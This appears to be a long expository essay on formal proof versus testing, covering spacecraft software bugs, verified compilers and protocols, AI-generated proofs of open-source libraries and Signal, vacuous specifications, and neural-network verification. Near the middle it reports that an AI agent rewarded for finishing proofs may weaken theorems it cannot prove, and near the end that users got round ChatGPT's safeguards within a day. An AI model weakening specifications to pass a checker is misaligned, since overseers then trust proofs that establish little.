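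It found five errors. Four were timing faults, and the fifth merely made some code run twice. The developers acknowledged that testing wouldn't have found them. In one of the timing faults, a task checked for new events and, if there were none, went to sleep until the next one. If an event arrived after the check but before the task was asleep, the task missed it and stayed asleep. The fix was to make the check and the wait a single step that nothing could interrupt.

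After this analysis, programmers made the same mistake in new code elsewhere in the Executive. Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule about 20 hours after taking control of the probe, because two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests. By the 3/λ rule, 300 hours without a failure support only a claim of less than one failure per 100 hours. A system that fails once per 100 hours has an 18% chance of failing within 20 hours, so the tests were far from ruling out a failure in that time. However, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999) report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that tests on the simplest simulators had uncovered more than 800 bugs in six months.

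Havelund and colleagues then tried to find the fault without being told where it was. Over one weekend they picked out about 700 suspicious lines, modelled the core of that code and ran a model checker, which reported the deadlock. Some of the team had recognised the pattern from 1997, so the search wasn't entirely blind. It still shows that the method could have caught the fault before launch if somebody had applied it to the new code. In 1997 the team was trying out model checking. Checking the whole program wasn't its job, and it lacked the resources to do so.

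The mission's engineers quickly wrote a fix, but the managers decided not to send it to the probe because it hadn't been tested enough. Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the fault still in place and met its remaining objectives.

Havelund and colleagues had checked a simplified model for Deep Space 1, and nobody had proved that the simplification preserved every error in the original, so the case is not strictly an example of a failed proof. The same kind of failure can happen after a full proof, because developers keep adding code and the proof covers only the version it was applied to.

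### Do the counts support proof's defenders?

Members of a system safety mailing list argued over what the results published by Fonseca and colleagues meant. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, pointed out that all the bugs were at the boundary between the proved parts and everything else. None were in the protocols that keep the servers consistent with one another, although these are notoriously hard to get right.

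Malhotra and colleagues, some of whom work for a formal verification company, make a related case for using proof in medical devices. A manufacturer that relies on testing releases its software with a list of known defects, while one that uses proof can also list which properties remain unproved and which assumptions the proofs depend on. Engineers then know where to look for problems and what to monitor. Elsewhere in the paper, Malhotra and colleagues claim that proof covers every scenario, "leaving nothing to chance". Their description of software released with unproved properties and unmet assumptions is more realistic.

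The table sorts the bugs in the two studies by where the researchers found them. It leaves out a handful of crashes in CompCert.

| Where the bug was | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | 0 |
| Verification tools or machine model | 3 | 2 |
| Code and resources at the edge of the proof | 11 | 6 |
| Logic of the proved core | 0 | 0 |

The defenders are right that the proved parts did much better. CompCert is the best evidence, because Yang and colleagues tested all the compilers in the same way. They found bugs in the middle end, the stage that rearranges a program to make it faster, in every compiler except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time. CompCert handles a large subset of C, so there is somewhat less to get wrong, but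 that is unlikely to explain such a clear difference.

The comparison for distributed systems is weaker because the unverified systems are large products with many users, while the verified ones are prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, with at least one in each system, but they warn against comparing the totals. They also searched the verified protocols directly for months and found no bugs in them, which is more convincing.

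They offer a plausible explanation. A proved component can break a proved property only if the program contains a mistake and the specification or the verifier contains a matching one. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance of occurring, both would occur in one case in 10,000. The mistakes aren't fully independent, as the 0.2-second cycle example shows, so the real protection is smaller, though it still seems considerable.

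Only some failures lie in named places that people can inspect. The faulty interface code typically came to a few hundred lines, and Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for such code that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Targeting tests so precisely would be much harder in a system with no proof. But a place gets named only if somebody thinks of it. Verdi's developers hadn't accounted for stack memory, and the gap in IronFleet's specification wasn't obvious at first even to the researchers who reported it.

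A system can also be unreliable even if its core has no bugs. Proving the protocols correct would have prevented only the 12 protocol bugs, about 2% of the 555 bugs reported for the four unverified systems. Management tools and data storage accounted for 70%. The 2% figure probably understates the benefit of proof, since protocol bugs can make servers disagree about the data and so may do more damage than most. But developers who want a dependable product would still have to extend the proof well beyond the protocol or test the rest thoroughly. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three verified systems, and it was the only one with no shim-layer bugs.

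Jones (2017), replying to Faria in the same discussion, objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques, and asked "which technique produces the most reliable software" for a given amount of resources. Neither study measured this. The seL4 proof took about nine times as much effort as writing the kernel, and nobody knows how many bugs a team would have found by spending that effort on tests. There is limited evidence for compilers, since Csmith found 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM after years of testing and heavy use. But their developers were also adding features and supporting many kinds of processor during those years, so this is not the equal comparison Jones asked for.

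## Has AI made proof cheap enough to replace tests?

The seL4 proof took about nine times as much effort as writing the kernel, because specialists had to find the invariants and guide a proof tool. Language models now do much of that work, so proof takes far less effort, at least for some kinds of software, but much still has to be tested.

Language models make mistakes, and in most jobs a person has to catch them, but in proof writing a program can do it. The model writes a proof for a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq), and a small checker inside the assistant verifies every step. If a step doesn't follow, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls proof writing one of the best applications for language models, since the checker will reject invented nonsense. Kleppmann also expects AI to increase the demand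 for proof, because people would otherwise have to review all the code that AI writes.

A model looking for the warehouse robot's invariant might first try d ≥ 0. The checker would reject the proof, because a robot moving at 2 m/s, 0.1 metres from the pallet, satisfies d ≥ 0 but will violate it a moment later whatever the software does. The failed attempt would use only some computing time, and the model might then try v² ≤ 2bd, which works.

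The checker can't judge whether a theorem is worth proving, so people have to. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes one way to divide the work, using liblzma, a widely used compression library. AI agents wrote and repaired proofs that parts of the library never misuse memory. They could also suggest changes to the specifications, but a person had to approve each one. Proofs about memory don't cover the process for building and releasing the software, which attackers used in the well-known 2024 attack on the library.

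Agents have also verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), the kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 for each line of code. Nobody has to read the proof, because Rocq checks it. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would crash it, and another in the formal model of the processor, which the proof assumes is correct.

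### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied the same division of work to a much larger body of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software.

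Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or mutated inputs to find failures. For each library, developers write a *harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A harness for an image library might try to decode the bytes as a picture. The test oracle only requires that the program not crash, misuse memory or fail any check that the developers wrote into the harness.

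A harness already contains most of a specification. Replacing "on the inputs we tried" with "on every input" turns it into a theorem, which states that for every string of bytes below a size limit, the compiled harness exits normally when it runs on a modelled computer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports a limit of 64 MB and 239 entry points, the places where a harness passes data into a library.

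The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer trying 10,000 inputs a second tests about 300 billion in a year, which is practically none of them. A proof covers them all with invariants, as in the robot example. For a loop that copies bytes into a block of memory, the invariant might be that the number of bytes copied so far never exceeds the size of the block. If no pass through the loop can break this, the copy stays within the block whatever the length or content of the input.

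Since the harnesses already existed, nobody had to write a new specification for each library. *Pre-QED* (2026), which appears to describe the same project under the name OSS-Verify, treats this as its central premise. Some harnesses check for more than crashes. For example, a harness may compress the input, decompress it and check that the result matches the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that the library never corrupts data by compressing and decompressing it.

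Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports a total of 180 million lines, while the software engineer Alperen Keles mentions a billion. *Pre-QED* puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. At that length, 239 proofs would come to about 143 million lines, so Smith's figure is much more plausible. The proofs need essentially no human review, but generating that much text with the model still costs money. *Pre-QED* lists reducing this cost among the improvements needed before verification can become as routine as fuzzing.

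Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. These libraries were already in a fuzzing project, so this is good evidence that attempting a proof finds faults that fuzzing misses. It's weaker evidence that the proof was necessary. Anthropic notes that AI can now find bugs easily, and a model told only to look for bugs might have found some of the same ones.

The theorems apply only to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, compiled with all their libraries included for RISC-V, an open processor design. Most laptops and servers use other processors, so they run different compiled code, which these proofs don't cover. The proofs also depend on models of the processor and of Linux. *Pre-QED* warns that fuzz harnesses may not suit verification. One likely problem is that a harness calls a library in only a few ways, so the theorem may not apply to an application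 that calls the same functions in a different order.

Other engineers are working on the processor limitation. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about a complete Linux process on x86, the design used in most PCs. Like Anthropic's, this proof is about compiled code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. This is an advantage because Yang and colleagues found hundreds of compiler bugs using random programs.

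### What Google DeepMind proved about Signal

In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. This is more ambitious than proving that an app won't crash, because an app can run for years without crashing and still leak every message.

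According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents worked on a small command-line program linked with Signal's own library. The proofs cover how two people set up a conversation and exchange messages, and they establish that outsiders can't read or forge the messages. They also establish *forward secrecy* (an attacker who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and *post-compromise security* (a conversation can become private again after a break-in).

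These results assume that the underlying encryption methods are sound and that the attacker has an ordinary computer. A separate, more abstract proof covers the secrecy of the initial handshake against a future quantum computer. The proofs don't cover key generation or the rest of Signal's library. Leaving out key generation is serious because an attacker who can guess the keys doesn't need to break anything else.

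The whole project took four weeks. Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement puts the proof at over three million lines, while the paper, according to EconoTimes, puts it at about 6.5 million. The 26,000 lines of security specifications and processor model that the proof relies on matter more, because Lean can't check that they describe the right thing. A careful reader covering 500 lines per working day would need more than ten weeks to read them, longer than the agents took to produce the entire proof.

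The team tested the specifications by putting two historical bugs back into copies of the program. The agents proved that each copy violated one of the security theorems. This is the same idea as deliberately breaking a program to see if its proof still succeeds. Two bugs are a small sample, but the proofs at least rule out a specification so weak that any program would satisfy it.

### Proofs of almost nothing

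Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two items in the wrong order. A verifier will accept a proof that the program meets the specification, but a unit test that supplies 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3 will catch the problem. To fix the specification, somebody has to add that the output must contain exactly the same items as the input.

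*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written programs come with proofs that establish very little. The researchers reproduced a published method in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny's verifier checks it, and a tool translates it into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, they ran the method ten times on each problem in three collections of short programming tasks.

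In Dafny, a programmer writes a *postcondition* to state what must be true when a piece of code finishes. Vempaty and colleagues counted how many accepted programs had any postcondition, and how many had one that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

| Collection of tasks | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a separate specification |
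|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

Around nine in ten of the "verified" programs therefore included no statement of what they were supposed to do, so the verifier couldn't check that they did it. It still checked a few useful things, such as that the program always finishes. The last column slightly overstates the problem, since a programmer can write a good postcondition without referring to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge this. They blame the habit of reporting the verifier's acceptance rate as if it measured correctness, rather than the original method, whose example prompt contains no postcondition.

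The main evidence that most of the programs worked came from the tests. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests. The 99.1% acceptance rate added little further evidence.

The researchers then tried their own method, which rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. On one collection of Rust programming tasks, it produced 1,080 fully verified programs, but 124 of them (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On a harder collection, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or translation errors, but weak specifications are an obvious possible cause.

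On the harder collection, 1,316 verified programs did pass the hidden tests. Only 535 of these also passed stricter checks, one of which turns the postcondition into a program and tests whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. So correct programs often had incorrect specifications. All these results come from one model, and newer models or better prompts might improve them.

People write bad specifications too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark for verified programming in Lean. They found that 80 of its 161 entries had arguably wrong reference specifications, which are meant to serve as the correct answers.

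Some bad specifications are much harder to spot than the one for sorting. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites an example in which a model had to translate a deliberately wrong claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The false claim became provable because anything follows from an assumption that is never true. A proof about the warehouse robot would be just as empty if its assumptions required the pallet to be both moving and stationary.

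Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. An agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem when it can't prove the real one. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in specifications getting expert attention, but their examples come from other people's research and are persuasive.

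A model of the program can be wrong in the same way. One team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that runs on several computers. Claude produced more or less the textbook version of the algorithm Etcd uses, with little connection to Etcd's code. The proofs about libraries and Signal avoid this problem because they are about the compiled program itself.

### Which is easier to trust, a proof or a failing test?

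Leo de Moura, who created Lean and works at Amazon Web Services, argues for machine-checked proof in an interview with Lorica (2026), *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*. Lean is a large piece of software, but anyone relying on a proof needs to trust only its small checker, whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. They can also export the proof and run it through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified.

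Lean (2026), a set of slides from the Lean project, describes how an AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean. The new version passed the library's test suite, and the AI also proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original, provided the output limit is large enough. No test suite could establish this theorem, yet it takes only a few lines to state and a programmer can read it in a minute.

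But even this theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The test suite is needed to show that the library compresses data and can read files from other programs.

A proof in Lean doesn't cover all the code that runs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

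Despite the title of *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about proof, but thinks it is harder for people to check than a bug report. Anyone can confirm a reported crash by running the program on the file that caused it. To check a claim that a program is formally verified, a reader has to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof tools, because a mistake in any of them could undermine the result.

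Keles also says this matters more now than it used to. When a proof took years of expert work, people could reasonably assume that the property it proved wasn't trivial, and other researchers then reviewed the proof and built on it. Keles's rough guess is that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand, and nobody is reviewing it at that rate. Keles wants people to stop calling software formally verified and instead name the properties that have been proved.

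That advice is sensible, and Vempaty and colleagues' results support it. But the comparison is a little unfair to proof, because a failing test shows that a program is wrong, while a proof is supposed to show that it's right. A fairer comparison is with a set of passing tests, which is also hard to judge because the reader has to work out what the tests missed. The 1.2-metre braking rule, for example, passed every test in a set that covered all of its code.

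The choice between proof and tests depends largely on how much a person has to read. A compression specification of a few lines is easier to check than a thousand tests, but Signal's 26,000 trusted lines may not be.

Engineers who already have a proof still find tests worthwhile. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. Its developers ran it on about 64 million deliberately damaged inputs, and it never crashed. They point out that these runs can't add anything to the proof but do test what it relies on, such as the compiler and the memory of a real machine.

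AI has made testing easier too, so comparing AI-written proofs with hand-written tests would be wrong. Luu observes in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* that it's easier than ever to reach a given level of quality if coding agents use good test techniques. Luu adds that software quality seems to be getting worse anyway, which suggests that many developers aren't asking agents for proofs or good tests.

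### What carries over to robots and vehicles

Robots run a lot of ordinary software, and making proofs easier to produce would help verify it. The attacks on the HACMS helicopter came from its camera software and a USB stick. Code that decodes images and reads files is the kind that developers fuzz, so proofs like Anthropic's could close off some of those routes of attack. Agents that can verify a kernel like xv6 could also make it easier to isolate a robot's critical programs from the rest.

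However, a no-crash proof would miss the warehouse robot's most dangerous bug. The braking function with the 1.2-metre threshold compares two numbers and returns the wrong answer without crashing, so Claude could prove that it exits normally on every input.

The developer could write a better harness by reusing the property-based test, which checks that v² ≤ 2bd still holds after each cycle. A hundred random draws usually find the fault, but trying to prove that this harness never fails would expose it every time. For a developer who already writes tests like this, AI could make it quite easy to move to a proof.

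The harness calculates the robot's next position by assuming that the brakes slow it at 2 m/s² and that each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. AI can write millions of lines of proof from those two assumptions, but somebody has to measure the brakes to find out whether the first one is true.

Each program in the Anthropic study also reads one input, processes it and exits, while a robot's controller runs indefinitely. The controller's decisions affect what its sensors read next, and a correct answer that arrives late can cause a crash. Many robots also run several programs at once, and the fault caused by a delayed sensor reading lies in how two of them interact. The xv6 proof covers shared memory and peripheral devices, so proofs about this kind of software are possible, but proving that a robot stops in time requires much more than proving that a kernel handles its devices correctly.

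AI-assisted proof may help most with software updates. After a significant change, developers can't rely fully on the miles a fleet has already driven, and AI can't make cars accumulate new ones any faster. Proofs also need repair after a change, but AI agents can do much of that work, as they did for liblzma. If agents can do in hours what took the seL4 team days, developers could re-prove a robot's braking rule every time they change it.

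## Can learned behaviour be proved correct or tested enough?

A person wrote the warehouse robot's braking formula, and every proof about it so far has taken the distance d as given. Suppose the developers replace the distance sensor with a camera and a neural network trained on thousands of photographs of pallets to estimate distance. The network is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from those photographs rather than from rules a person wrote.

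To prove the network correct, an engineer first has to specify what it should do. "Whenever the camera sees a pallet at distance d, the estimate is at most d" isn't precise enough for a proof, because the network receives only a grid of brightness values, and nobody has a formula that picks out the grids that show a pallet. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem with "pedestrian", which has to cover people in wheelchairs, people in costume and people half hidden by a van. A formula for "pedestrian" that a computer could evaluate would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the developers wouldn't need the network.

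A tester can manage without the formula, because a person can look at each photograph and say what is in it, but it is hard to draw conclusions from the results. A colour image of only 84 by 28 pixels has 7,056 brightness values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible images has about 17,000 digits. The braking rule also has a huge number of possible inputs, but at any given speed it has a single threshold, so a tester knows where to look for mistakes. A network's thresholds are spread across thousands of neurons, and none of them corresponds to anything a tester would recognise. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that even slight changes to the input can make a network react in unexpected and incorrect ways. If the robot judges the distance correctly in one photograph, that is therefore weak evidence that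 it will do so in the same aisle when the light is a little dimmer.

Researchers therefore often prove a more modest property called *local robustness*. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image in which no brightness value differs from the original by more than a small amount, ε. ε is often 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. This specification doesn't require defining a pedestrian, but it covers only images within ε of that photograph.

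### Pushing a range through the network

The main technique for proving such properties is *bound propagation*. A neuron in a typical network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple function such as ReLU(x), which returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Bound propagation starts with a range of values for each input instead of a single value, works out the range that each neuron in the first layer can produce, and passes these ranges to the next layer.

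For example, if x can be anything from 0 to 1, then 2x − 1 is between −1 and 1, and ReLU(2x − 1) is between 0 and 1. At the last layer, the verifier has a range that contains every output the network can produce from the original set of inputs. If every value in that range is acceptable, the network's output is acceptable for every input in the set, including inputs that nobody has tried.

The calculated range can be much wider than the true one. Suppose one layer has two identical neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. But for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic treats the two neurons' outputs as if they could vary independently between 0 and 1, even though both depend on the same x. It therefore calculates a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1. In a real network, thousands of neurons depend on the same inputs, and the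 error can grow with each layer.

Better verifiers keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just x, so the verifier computes the difference as x − x, which is 0. A range that includes both negative and positive numbers is harder, because ReLU bends at zero. If x is between −1 and 1, the verifier can bound ReLU(x) between two straight lines, x/2 below and (x + 1)/2 above. The difference between the two neurons is then at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and at least −1/2. This range is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but still not exact.

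The verifier can remove the rest of the error by splitting the range at zero. Below zero both neurons return 0, and above zero both return x, so the difference is 0 in each half. This combination of bounding and splitting, called *branch and bound*, can eventually settle any question about a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic. However, each neuron whose input might fall on either side of zero may need its own split, and each split can double the number of cases. Tran and Xiang note that even simple properties of networks are NP-complete to check, so no known method is fast on every network.

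As with ordinary software, a failed proof doesn't always mean the network is wrong, because the bounds may be too loose. A verifier can show that the network is wrong by finding a counterexample, a single input that leads to a bad output.

### How large a network can be verified?

Each year, researchers run their verifiers on a shared set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 queries, each a check of whether one of 467 networks has a particular property. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182, more than a third of its answers.

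The table gives the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| What the networks do | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify photographs (one network with 138 million parameters) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Detect objects (a reduced version of a standard detector) | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
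| Estimate the distance to a car in a generated image | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify photographs using small transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The aircraft networks have 300 neurons each and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Their designers could write meaningful requirements because each input is a physical quantity, not a pixel. Verifying these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 queries with a limit of about two minutes each.

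The traffic-sign results are less encouraging. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and in 36 cases the winning tool found a slightly altered image that the network classified differently. The networks are unusual because most of their weights can be only 1 or −1, so the result doesn't apply to every sign detector. But it shows that verification can find errors that an ordinary test set may miss, since two of the three networks had scored over 95% on German road signs.

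The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. The 138-million-parameter network is the largest in the competition, but some of the 18 queries about it changed only a single pixel. Another set of problems was about whether an indoor robot would still recognise an object after its camera moved. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which the warehouse robot covers in five millionths of a second.

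Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One set of problems used image classifiers trained to make robustness proofs possible. One classifier labelled about 83.5% of a standard collection of small photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness to changes of 2/255 for 66% of the photographs. When the same design was trained to withstand changes of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 57% and the proved share to 35%. A developer who wanted the stronger guarantee would have to accept many more ordinary mistakes.

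Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one incorrect answer in the main track, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. One tool reported proving all 200 properties of the small transformers, while the overall winner proved only 123. The result may be correct, but the designers of that problem set had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" would probably have escaped a penalty. Lean's small checker is designed to catch this kind of error. The competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that another program can check, but Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

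Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds each result. To allow for this, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the requirement by a small margin. One tool could then prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but they acknowledge that results very close to the limit can still depend on how a particular computer does its arithmetic.

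The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 queries with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI is therefore making it easier to build these verifiers and to write proofs about ordinary software, but there is still no formal definition of a pedestrian.

### Describing what the camera might see

One way around the missing definition is to specify what the whole machine should do. The warehouse robot must keep d above zero, which can be stated without referring to pixels. Tran and Xiang distinguish verifying a network that controls a physical system from verifying a network by itself. The first is harder because each output changes the robot's position and therefore the network's next input. It also requires a mathematical description of the images the camera will produce at each position.

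The competition's distance problems use a second neural network for this. It takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a picture of a car at that distance. The verifier then checks whether the first network's estimate stays close to the requested distance for every setting within a small range. This check is nearly the specification the warehouse robot needs. Having five inputs instead of thousands of pixels makes the problem manageable, and the winner found errors in 12 of 21 cases. However, the proof covers only pictures the second network can draw, and nobody has proved that real cameras never produce anything else.

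In their September 2026 study, Ghalan and colleagues used images from a driving simulator to train four small networks to steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 at 20 mph using one camera. For each of two roads, a highway and a city arterial, they trained one network on images in clear conditions and another on images in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons.

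At each recorded position on the road, the researchers had the simulator draw the same view in clear weather and in, say, fog. They then blended the two pictures:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear)

At s = 0 the image is clear, at s = 1 it shows the full fog, and in between it is a mixture, so the verifier has to handle only one unknown number at each position instead of thousands of separate pixels. It divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used bound propagation on each to bound how far the fog could turn the steering from the same network's clear-weather output. Splitting the range makes the bounds tighter. For example, for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 on the whole interval, but −1/16 to 1/16 when the interval is split into 16 equal pieces.

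The researchers next calculated how much steering error the car could tolerate. The car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. A small, constant steering error of Δ radians, held for T seconds at speed v, moves a car with wheelbase L sideways by about v²T²Δ/(2L). They set T at 1.85 seconds, which gives a limit of about 0.84 degrees. They compared this limit with the average deviation along the whole route, since a momentary error to the left followed by one to the right does little harm.

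They also drove every network in the simulator at full fog, night and low sun. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Kept lane, proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Kept lane, proved | Kept lane, proved | Kept lane, proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved | Left lane, not proved |
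| Arterial, all conditions | Kept lane, not proved | Kept lane, not proved | Kept lane, proved |

The verdicts agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no network that passed the proof left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the value of T by looking at when cars began to leave their lane on that road. They kept the same value for the arterial, so its results are a fairer test.

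In the two cases that disagree, the calculation allowed a different strength of fog or darkness at each of 133 positions. Ten strengths at each position would give 10¹³³ combinations, far more than anyone could simulate. The researchers found combinations that push the steering past the limit, so loose bounds didn't cause the refusals. Fog is unlikely to thicken and thin at exactly the worst places, although real fog is patchy and the simulator's isn't.

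Low sun and fog caused larger steering errors at some partial strengths than at full strength. On the arterial, the network trained only on clear images had an average steering error of 37% of the limit in full low sun, so a calculation at full strength alone would have passed it. At 60% strength the error was 187% of the limit. In fog it was 69% of the limit at full strength and 101% at 41% strength. Checking only the conditions that the simulator had drawn would have missed both problems.

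Ghalan and colleagues say this explains why the car left its lane on every attempt in these two conditions, but the explanation is incomplete. The car drove in both conditions at full strength, where the calculated error was within the limit. Nobody has yet tested the car at partial strengths, and the averaged error probably misses something important, such as a large mistake in a single bend.

The one informative proof on the arterial has a related weakness. In low sun, the network trained on all conditions strayed 2.19 feet from the centre of its lane, which is the entire margin. At night it strayed only 1 foot, but the proof failed. The calculation measures how much the disturbance adds to the steering error, and this car already strayed 1.3 feet in clear weather. A proof meant to support a safety claim would first have to subtract this 1.3 feet from the margin.

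Even so, each calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as one simulated test, and covered every blend between two conditions. This seems a useful addition to testing as long as developers remember that a blend halfway between a picture of noon and a picture of midnight is not a picture of dusk. The researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it at random, and they abandoned a physical formula for fog because it affected the network far more strongly than the simulator's fog did.

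### From steering networks to general AI agents

The language models that run general AI agents are much harder to verify than a steering network, because a steering network has one output and everyone agrees on roughly what it should do.

They are transformers, which use attention to set how much each part of the input affects the others. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so straight-line bounds fit it less well than they fit ReLU. The competition's set of small transformers contains two networks with about 70,000 parameters, two or three layers, and an accuracy of around 60%. A language model with a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is tens of thousands of times larger.

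Trying every input is also impossible in practice. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try all of them in the worst case. The alternative is to restrict the inputs to a set that is simple to describe, such as sentences that follow a fixed pattern. That could work for a robot that accepts 40 standard commands, but not for an assistant that people can ask anything.

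The largest obstacle is that the harms people want an agent to avoid, such as defrauding someone or helping build a weapon, depend on what happens in the world after the agent produces its text. Even a perfect verifier would not remove this obstacle. The same paragraph of chemistry, for example, can be harmless or dangerous depending on who reads it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to state and prove requirements about an AI system's effects on the world. The proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of that model. A *verifier* produces an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model.

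For the warehouse robot, the world model is the set of equations for motion and braking, the specification is that d stays above zero, and the verifier is the program that checks the proof. The proposal extends this arrangement to systems whose surroundings nobody can describe exactly. The world model may be a range of possible models, each with a probability, and it should err on the side of caution. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof. Dalrymple and colleagues think the acceptable level of risk should ideally come from public deliberation.

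Their main argument for the proposal is that tests can't give enough confidence in powerful systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins, load tests and inspections.

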